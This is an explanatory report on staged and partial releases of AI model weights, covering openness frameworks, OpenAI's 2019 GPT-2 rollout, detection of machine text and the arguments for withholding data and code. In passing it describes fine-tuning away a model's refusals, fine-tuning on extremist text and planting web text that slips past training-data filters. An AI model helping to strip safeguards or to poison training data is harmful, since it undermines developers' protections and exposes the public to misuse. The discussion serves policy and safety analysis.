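# Staged and partial release of AI model weights: does withholding training data and code reduce misuse without reducing scrutiny?

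## What a model release contains and what can be held back

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. How well it does this depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them can use the model and modify it. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the weights. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, which is how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally treat their most advanced models, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta has published open-weight models since it launched its Llama family in February 2023, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai also publish theirs.

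Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold their training data and training code. Some also release in stages, starting with a smaller model or more restricted access. Supporters think these practices limit misuse, while critics think they mainly make it harder for outsiders to check the model.

### How a model is made, and what the process leaves behind

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how a recent model was made. The Olmo 3 models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Their training began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The team used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources and including many academic papers. It then trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen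 maths, code and general knowledge, and after that on material rich in long documents (50 billion tokens for the smaller model, 100 billion for the larger). The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice answering questions or refusing requests.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For its reasoning model, the Olmo team first trained on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good attempts. Developers add many safeguards at this stage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, describes using post-training to teach them to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining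 text.

A developer can publish or keep each of the following:

- Pretraining data. Its holder can search it for private, copyrighted or dangerous material, check whether test questions leaked into it, and train another model on it.
- Post-training data, meaning the example answers, ranked pairs and practice problems. Its holder can see what the developer taught the model to do and to refuse, and can give a different base model the same lessons.
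- Training code, including the code that cleaned and mixed the data. With the data and enough chips, its holder can repeat the training, or change one step and see what difference it makes.
- Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved partway through. Their holder can trace when an ability or a flaw appeared without paying for the training. The base model is one of these, and some developers withhold even that: Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, has no published base version.
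- Final weights. Their holder can run the model privately, fine-tune it (train it further on a small amount of new data) and examine its internal workings.
- Inference code, the program that runs the weights. Its holder can get the model working as the developer intended, though general-purpose programs often do the job as well.
- Evaluations, meaning the test questions, the scoring code and the results. Their holder can rerun the tests and compare scores.
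- Documentation, such as a technical report or a model card (a short account of a model's uses, limits and test results). Its reader learns how the developer describes the model, and has to take much of that on trust.

These items differ greatly in how much they cost to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight reasoning model for about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which they price at $2.75 million, or $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million. Once trained, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Downloading the weights avoids the cost of training, which someone with only the data and code would still have to pay.

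### Which components, when, and to whom

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, separate several decisions that public argument tends to run together. A developer decides which components to publish, when to publish them, and who may have them. (Kapoor and colleagues add the purposes for which people may use them, which is a matter for licences.)

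A fully open release contains the weights, the training data, the training code and usually intermediate checkpoints. A weights-only release is an open-weight release without the training data or training code. A partial release is any release that includes some components but not others, which covers both weights-only releases and datasets published without a model.

A staged release widens over time, by model size, audience or kind of access. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) used the term for publishing GPT-2, an early language model, one size at a time. Z.ai staged GLM-5.3 by kind of access. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the company launched the model in August 2026 and promised to release the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation.

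A developer can limit the audience through structured access, in which people use the model through a channel the developer controls and chosen users get more access. OpenAI did something close to this in May 2019, when it shared the two largest versions of GPT-2 with partners in AI and security while the public had only the smaller ones.

A release can be staged, partial, or both. GPT-2's release was both. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company had published all the weights by the time the staged release ended in November 2019. It had not published the training corpus, WebText, or the code that assembled it, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*.

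### Two ways of grading openness

Developers use "open source" loosely for AI, and two bodies have tried to define it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, sets a pass-or-fail test in its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. To pass, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

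Developers can sometimes meet that last requirement without releasing all the data. The Open Source Initiative expects them to include all the training data they can legally share. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, it accepts a full description of where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

The other scheme, *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), divides a release into 17 components and grades releases into three classes. It separates two ideas that are both described as "open": completeness, which is how many of the components a developer publishes, and openness, which is whether their licences are permissive.

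Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture and final weights with basic documentation, including a summary of the data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a detailed research paper. A weights-only release can therefore reach no higher than Class III. White and colleagues consider Class III enough for modifying a model and building on it, but not for confirming all of its producer's claims.

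The two schemes differ on data. The Open Source Initiative accepts a description of training data that a developer cannot legally share, while White and colleagues require the datasets themselves for Class I, under any licence or none. Licence terms can also produce odd classifications. Z.ai requires very large companies to pass a security review before selling hosted access to GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3*, a commentary by the Italian IT company noze. White and colleagues do not count components under restrictive licences, so this clause would seem to exclude GLM-5.3 from every class, although anyone can download it.

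Both schemes grade a release by what an honest user can do with it, so a high grade is not evidence of a higher or lower risk of misuse.

### Six releases compared

The six releases below range from nearly everything published to little beyond the weights. The developers' own documents cover four of them. For GLM-5.3, the main document is Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The classifications of Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Meta's Llama 3 come from outsiders. In slides from January, OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, lists Pythia as an example of Open Source AI and Llama among the systems that do not qualify. Ettinger and colleagues also classify Llama 3 as open-weight.

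| Release | Published | Held back | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Weights in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months; code for generating text; paper; model card; 250,000 documents from the WebText test set | The WebText training set and the code that built it; training code | OpenAI; OpenAI; OpenWebText2 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | Weights, checkpoints, training data, training code | No major component | OSPO Alliance; Kapoor and colleagues |
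| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Final weights, documentation | Training data, training code | Ettinger and colleagues; OSPO Alliance |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Final weights in two sizes, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), reference code for running the models, model card | Training data, training code, test versions fine-tuned for misuse | OpenAI |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Weights, all intermediate checkpoints, data for every stage, training and data-processing code, evaluation code, training logs | No major component | Ettinger and colleagues |
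| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, 2026) | Final weights, after a delay; benchmark scores with test settings; instructions for running the model | Training data, code for the full training run | *GLM-5.3* |

A yes-or-no table doesn't show how much each developer disclosed. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss pretraining data in a few lines, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. The Olmo team published the actual mix of about 6 trillion tokens and the 9-trillion-token pool it came from.

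Developers can also release only part of their training code. In *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the repository for the preceding models, Z.ai directs users who want to fine-tune them to slime, the reinforcement learning framework its own team uses. Outsiders can therefore use one of Z.ai's training tools without having the data and settings that produced the model.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

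A developer can add to a release later but can hardly take anything back. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can take down its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, this stops some new downloads, but every existing copy still works, and users can share copies directly. Limits on who may download the weights fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

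People copy released weights quickly. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 25 August 2026, and by 2 September users had downloaded them 94,403 times, by noze's count. One outside group's compressed versions, which run on cheaper hardware, had another 74,544 downloads.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or repair the copies people have downloaded. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter or close an abuser's account at any time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, calls open-weight release "one-directional" and notes that a corrected version helps only if users adopt it. OpenAI concedes that after gpt-oss was released, attackers could fine-tune away its refusals and the company could neither add protections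 nor revoke access.

Published data and code are as hard to recall as published weights. A developer who has withheld them can still release them later, which gives some reason to hesitate when the risk is unclear. The strength of that reason depends on what the data or code would add to the weights already in circulation.

### Misuse, scrutiny and marginal risk

Misuse here means deliberate harmful use, such as fraud or help with a weapon. It excludes accidents, such as when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Scrutiny means people outside the developer examining a model for flaws and checking the developer's claims about it.

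Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools, is a more useful measure than whether someone could misuse the release. Any model that can write emails can write fraudulent ones. Kapoor and colleagues include closed models and ordinary web search in the comparison. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, then compared it with open models already available. On most of the tests, at least one existing model performed nearly as well without such tuning, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

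The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Each open-weight release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a lot. The baseline also depends on which component is being released. For the weights of a new model, it is a world without that model. If a model's weights are already public, anyone can run and fine-tune it, so only the further risk added by its training data and code counts against publishing them.

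Whether withholding training data and code reduces misuse without reducing scrutiny depends partly on what they would let someone with harmful aims do that the weights alone would not. It also depends on which flaws outside researchers could find, or which claims they could check, only with the data and code. These answers can differ, since a dataset might be indispensable to an auditor and nearly useless to a fraudster, or the reverse. Staged release also affects both groups, because a delay keeps the weights from misusers and independent examiners alike. The value of the delay depends on what each group would have done with the weights in that time, and on how the developer uses it.

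## The GPT-2 release of 2019

GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text coherently for a page or more, much better than earlier language models could. When OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Over the next nine months it published the larger versions one by one, while outside partners studied them and its own staff watched for misuse. Meanwhile, other groups were rebuilding the model, and by the time the largest version came out in November, people could already download rival models of about the same size.

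### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of reasonable quality, it followed links from Reddit that had earned at least 3 "karma", a score that reflects other users' votes. In February it published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model.

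That code also revealed part of the training recipe, because it set out the structure of the model. In an interview for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, a student who later tried to rebuild GPT-2 called the code "basically 80% of what you need".

OpenAI did not mention stages in February. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. Only in May, when it published the second model, did it describe its plan as a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, give the full sequence. (The early announcements put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million weights. The later figures are below.)

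| Month in 2019 | Weights published | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Outputs from all four models; a sample of WebText; a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report; a template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a stronger detector |

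OpenAI gave different reasons for going ahead at each stage. In May, it thought many others could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, it cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse. It also said that, although larger models had come out since August, it was finishing the plan partly to give other developers a complete test case.

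OpenAI released the model weights in stages but never did the same with the training data. Apart from the sample in May, it published only a list of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to WebText. In November it announced "code and model weights" without saying which code it meant, and Solaiman and colleagues list no release of training code in their timeline.

Many language researchers disliked the decision from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that they worried about misuse, but that the decision was partly symbolic. They expected more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to withholding things before then.

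### What the partners found

From May, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

OpenAI's partners had to report on their progress every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. To publish, they needed OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues mention no refusals. Still, in the months when outside findings could have changed the release, OpenAI chose who examined the largest models and could veto what they published. Shevlane notes that most other researchers had to wait for the public release.

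In their first test, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had each model write 20 continuations of a real New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable. Survey respondents found the selected text from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real articles.

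In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor, since a spammer working at scale would not have one. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program stripped out stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The first gap was statistically significant, but the second was not. Many readers explained away errors they had noticed because the story seemed plausible overall.

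These scores come only from stories that began from the first sentence of one article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain tested the models in surveys one after another rather than side by side. They also left out the 124-million-parameter model, the only one the public had from February to May, so the scores cannot show how much the May release added.

OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 for the 774-million model to 6.91 for the largest model as a reason to release the largest. But OpenAI had set that baseline itself by releasing the 774-million model two months before Kreps and McCain reported these scores. Measured from the 355-million model, the increase was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. By contrast, OpenAI said in August that the earlier Cornell results had made it more cautious about releasing language models, in the same post that announced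 the 774-million release.

The Middlebury team tested whether someone could turn GPT-2 into a propaganda tool by fine-tuning it. They assembled four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each, generated about 50 prompted texts per copy, and compared the texts' vocabulary and topics with those of the source material. The copies quickly picked up each ideology's distinctive terms, and software could sort most of their outputs by topic. Some outputs departed from the intended message, and one from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam.

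The study showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing, but not that its output could persuade anyone. The team had planned a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could identify the generated texts, but had not yet run it. The team used OpenAI's weights and texts it had collected itself, and its method did not require WebText, GPT-2's training data.

### Detecting machine-written text

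Researchers need labelled examples of both machine and human writing to build a detector. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and sampling method (the rule for picking each next word), along with the sample of WebText. If the human examples had come from novels, a detector could have scored well just by telling novels from web pages. GPT-2 had learned to imitate WebText, so the remaining differences between its outputs and the sample were more likely to be signs of machine writing.

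The outputs also came from the two models that the public could not yet download, so researchers could start preparing for those models without the weights. This was useful because, in OpenAI's later tests, a detector trained on a small model's text did much worse on text from larger models, while one trained on a larger model's text worked well on text from smaller ones. Published outputs are also of little use to spammers, who would need text on topics they chose.

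How well detection worked depended on the method and on the text:

| Detector | Text it had to classify | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts words and word pairs | GPT-2 choosing freely among words | 88% for the smallest model, 74% for the largest |
| The same program | GPT-2 choosing among the 40 likeliest words | 97% for the smallest, 93% for the largest |
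| GPT-2 itself, using the probability it assigns to a text | GPT-2 choosing among the 40 likeliest words | 83–85% |
| The same method | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews | 76% |
| Fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, another language model | The largest GPT-2 | About 95% |

The fall to 76% shows that an adversary could weaken a detector by fine-tuning the model. But this result is for one of the weaker detection methods, so it does not show how far the 95% detector's accuracy would have fallen. That detector also needed about 70 English words to pass 90% accuracy.

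OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If a 95% accurate detector made errors equally often on human and machine text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people. Platforms would also have to look at other signs, such as how many accounts share an IP address. OpenAI published the detector in November, while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

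A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI thought defenders needed the weights as well. In late May it announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that it had trained on news articles to write and recognise fake news. The team published the training code and the smaller models, and shared the largest model with researchers who applied. By July, more than 30 research teams had it.

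Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that existing models were not good or controllable enough to do serious damage. Grover's largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary would build a bigger model instead of downloading Grover. Defenders needed a strong generator to study, and a strong generator could itself become a strong detector. Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy, depending on how the adversary had generated the articles, and flagged news written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without having trained on GPT-2's output.

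Later results supported this only in part. In a small test, the Middlebury team ran its extremist texts through Grover, which missed most of them. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one network would be grounds for suspicion. Solaiman and colleagues also found that RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. So for detection, defenders needed plenty of the generator's output but perhaps not its weights. They would still have needed the weights to study how fine-tuning changes that output, as the Middlebury team did.

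### What OpenAI watched for, and what it could not see

Solaiman and colleagues divide potential misusers into three groups by skill and resources. The least skilled might be curious or have an ideological motive. The next group can program well enough to build a tool for spam or fake news. The most capable are well-funded organisations with long-term aims, such as hacking groups that work for governments.

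OpenAI looked for the first two groups by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, but there was less of this discussion by mid-May. Those involved showed little understanding of machine learning. A few described explicit plans in public, but OpenAI found nobody clearly sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. In the following months it saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found nobody writing code or instructions for doing so.

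OpenAI could observe little of the third group, so its monitoring was best at finding the people who posed the least threat. Solaiman and colleagues thought the third group was the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, but said that such groups are notoriously hard to monitor and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say for what purpose.

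The findings are also limited to the period before OpenAI released the largest model's weights, because it published the two together. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's smaller versions and, from late summer, a few models by others.

### How outsiders rebuilt the model and the data

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he wrote that it took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google gave him free time on its specialised AI chips, which he valued at around $43,000 when he spoke to Shevlane. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

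Leahy's copy was much weaker than the original. In *Addendum* (2019), he compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. His model scored 43.79 to GPT-2's 18.67 on one standard test, and 109.47 to 8.63 on another. He suspected it wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and blamed differences in his training setup. Without the training code, he had been unsure of several settings, including how OpenAI had varied the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Withholding the code seems to have hindered his replication, though he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

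In the end, Leahy did not publish. He had at first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. A call with its staff changed his view of the company and made him think the dangers were greater, but he was still inclined to publish. Shevlane reports that a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then persuaded him not to. The researcher did not expect GPT-2 itself to do much harm, but thought AI developers needed to establish a norm of caution before they built more dangerous systems. Leahy did not want to become famous for breaking that norm.

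Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, did publish a copy in August. On most tests it did slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that training the model cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again provided the computing free. By Shevlane's account, the whole project used $500,000 worth of computing because the students trained ten versions, the first of which was the best. One student thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. The students argued that many others could also copy GPT-2, and that large models were the best tool against machine-written text, so releasing theirs was a reasonable step towards countering abuse.

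The students adapted Grover's training code and barely changed its settings. Leahy had worked mostly in April and May, before that code was public. Within months, another team had published a good substitute for OpenAI's code, so OpenAI gained less by withholding its own.

They rebuilt the data from OpenAI's short description of it:

1. They took links from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes.
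2. They dropped links to files unlikely to contain usable text, such as videos, and links to Wikipedia, which several standard tests draw on.
3. They extracted the text and kept only English pages.
4. They removed near-duplicates and very short documents.

They published the result as OpenWebTextCorpus. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's. They also tried several times, without success, to ask the GPT-2 team about other details of the model and its evaluation. Documents in the WebText sample that OpenAI had released ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens, while those in OpenWebTextCorpus had a higher minimum length and no maximum.

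Withholding WebText did little to stop anyone from training a comparable model, because OpenWebTextCorpus was a close enough substitute. OpenWebTextCorpus was less useful for examining GPT-2 itself. Solaiman and colleagues noticed, for example, that GPT-2 strongly associated the word "God" with Christianity, and suggested that WebText might contain a lot of Christian text. An outsider could roughly check this against OpenAI's sample of WebText, but would have needed the full dataset to find out whether GPT-2 was trained on a particular person's private information.

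In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Users could steer it more easily than GPT-2, for instance towards the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. The Grover team also released its largest model that month, on the grounds that similar ones were already available. Several other companies waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back their larger models, and the chipmaker Nvidia published the training code for an 8.3-billion-weight model without the weights.

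Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2.

### The release as an experiment

OpenAI wanted other developers to learn from the GPT-2 release and left an unusually detailed record of it. But the release had no comparison group for testing whether staging reduces misuse, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

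Salesforce published CTRL at full size all at once, which makes it a rough comparison for GPT-2. Two months later, OpenAI reported no significant move towards misusing language models. This is weak evidence against the idea that delaying GPT-2's full release had prevented misuse, since two months is a short time and OpenAI's monitoring would have missed the most capable groups whichever model they used.

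OpenAI also delayed the weights and withheld the data and training code at the same time. It never published one of the larger models with its data, or the data without the weights, so even if misuse had clearly fallen, researchers could not have told which measure was responsible. Once OpenGPT-2 and OpenWebTextCorpus were available, neither measure fully kept the public from getting a similar model or dataset.

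The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" could mean that the delay worked by giving platforms and readers time to prepare. It could also mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that people misused it where OpenAI could not see. OpenAI's evidence favours the second explanation, at least for less skilled misusers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that these misusers posed a less immediate threat than the team had previously thought, and that getting consistently convincing text out of a language model still took a lot of human supervision. Zellers had made much the same point in July. For government-backed groups, the evidence does not show which of the three explanations is right.

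The announcement also affected the results. OpenAI's warnings drew press attention, which made some companies reluctant to publish their own models and so lengthened the delay. The same attention prompted some of the forum talk about misuse, and Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 had made replicating it more appealing. OpenAI also did not say in advance what result would stop the next stage. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it gave no threshold for either.

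Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, later compared the problem of timing to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024, the smallest GPT-2 had become very cheap to reproduce, and one program could train it from scratch on a single server with eight chips (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

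## The case for releasing in stages and holding components back

OpenAI held back the larger GPT-2 models in 2019 because it feared people would misuse them. Developers who defend staged release today add that it gives others time to prepare for a model while its developer still controls it. This argument concerns when to publish weights. Permanently withholding training data and code needs a different argument, which developers have made in much less detail.

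### Widening access step by step

Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, makes the fullest recent case for staging in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company wants strong models to be open, arguing that people doing a job know best what an AI should do for them, and that without open models a few labs would hold most of the expertise. But nobody can recall published weights, so it concludes that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

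Thinking Machines' main example is computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks on them without human guidance. Software companies that get such a model first can fix their flaws before anyone exploits them. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can target systems that nobody has fixed yet. Thinking Machines does not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall. It argues that defenders have to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that "every expansion of access also expands who can misuse them", so it proposes giving defenders access first.

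| Kind of access | Who gets it | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the hosted model | Selected defenders | They find and fix weaknesses, and learn what misuse to expect |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | They build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Direct access to the weights | Vetted safety researchers | They learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model |
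| Monitored use of the hosted model | The public | The developer sees what misuse people attempt while it can still block them |
| Open weights | Anyone | People can run, study and change the model without permission |

The first step comes from a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access.

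In hosted fine-tuning, users supply their own data and training methods while the provider keeps the weights on its servers. Thinking Machines thinks this provides most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that users could do more harm this way than with ordinary hosted use, but the provider can still monitor for abuse and close accounts. The company runs such a service, Tinker, so it would gain if other developers adopted this step.

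Its examples show that fine-tuning helps defenders, but they don't show that hosted fine-tuning would be enough. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into models that check text against a safety policy, but it already had the weights. Thinking Machines says open weights helped researchers learn how easily people can remove a model's refusals. That supports giving researchers deep access more strongly than it supports vetting them first, since anyone could download those models.

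Thinking Machines would widen access to a model only when the evidence supports it, and does not assume that every model will end up with open weights. A model that is too risky to publish today could become safe enough later if defences improve. Thinking Machines also wants each stage of release to follow quickly, because defenders learn little that is useful from a model that other models have surpassed.

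The proposal does not yet specify what evidence would justify the next step, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Thinking Machines says it will publish more detailed criteria. Until it does, a developer could follow the proposal and still widen access whenever it liked, much as OpenAI could with GPT-2. Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling models after tests suggested that they added little to the risk from existing open models, so the staged process is mainly intended for stronger models.

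### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, fit staged release into a general method for managing risk. They sort models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards or fine-tunes the model to do harm. The developer publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems through whatever feedback it can get.
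- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take precautions. The developer releases in stages, limits access to vetted people, or offers hosted use while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the model has crossed a red line, for example in biology or cyber attacks. The developer suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model.

When a model stays on the developer's servers, yellow-zone precautions include checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing how customers deploy the model. Publishing the weights would remove these precautions, which made the risk tolerable. Safety training would remain, but attackers can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues put staged release in the yellow zone because it keeps the precautions working for longer.

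For the same reason, they set a lower threshold for calling a model dangerous if its weights are open than if it is hosted. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. The same model could then be rated green as a hosted service and yellow as a download.

To place a model, a developer weighs where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from yellow to green without changing if society became better able to cope with the harm, for example because companies had repaired the flaws it could exploit. But if defences do not improve during the delay, the developer gives up its controls and publishes a model that is as dangerous as before.

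The boundaries between zones also depend heavily on judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the four factors together rather than setting a test for each, and they accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Their example of staging is Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 three months earlier, so Z.ai was partly describing what it had already done. They do ask developers to review their thresholds periodically, to catch small risks that build up over successive releases.

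### Keeping back data and code

Both proposals are mostly about weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how publishing each component helps attackers and defenders. It recommends no particular level of openness, but it contains most of what someone would need to argue for weights-only release.

One argument for withholding training data and code is that they help others build an equal or stronger model. Someone with only the weights can fine-tune them, but earlier research cited by Zingg and colleagues found that a model's original training limits how much fine-tuning can add. With the data and code, a well-funded group could repeat the training on a larger scale, or leave out whatever the developer did to make the model safer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI once avoided releasing open models partly because of a similar worry, that Chinese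 firms would use its technology to improve their own.

This argument applies only to groups that can afford to train a large model. Zingg and colleagues think chips, data centres and skilled staff are usually harder to get than the recipe. The argument also treats all rivals alike, although most groups that would use a published recipe don't want to cause harm.

A second argument for withholding training data is that text collected from the web contains personal information and copyrighted work. Publishing the dataset makes all of this material available at once. Researchers have extracted training text by prompting models, including closed ones, so keeping the dataset private does not fully hide it. Developers can remove personal details before training, but the methods miss some and also delete useful text.

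The privacy case for withholding training data is strongest for data that was never on the open web. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta's training data now includes people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. Few of those people would expect their chats to appear in a public download. The case for withholding is weaker for hazardous technical text from public websites, since publishing the dataset would mostly save someone with harmful aims some searching.

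The third argument is that the data and code would help attackers find weaknesses. Data can reveal which kinds of request a model has had little safety training on. Code can reveal how the developer filters its data, which would help someone plant harmful text on public websites that passes the filter and ends up in a later model's training data. Zingg and colleagues are particularly worried about the second possibility, because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer has published the weights.

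They also find that weights help attackers more than data or code do. A developer that publishes weights but withholds data has already released the component most useful to attackers, so the map argument does little to justify withholding the data for that model. It is a better reason to keep the details of a filter private, since the developer may use the same filter again.

### The reasons developers give

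Developers of open-weight models disclose little about how the models were trained. Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 releases against 24 requirements about pretraining in *What Carries Forward?*. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the dataset, but none provided access to the training code or enough information to reproduce the data. None did partly because Islam and Zaman put releases with substantial access to data and code in a separate group.

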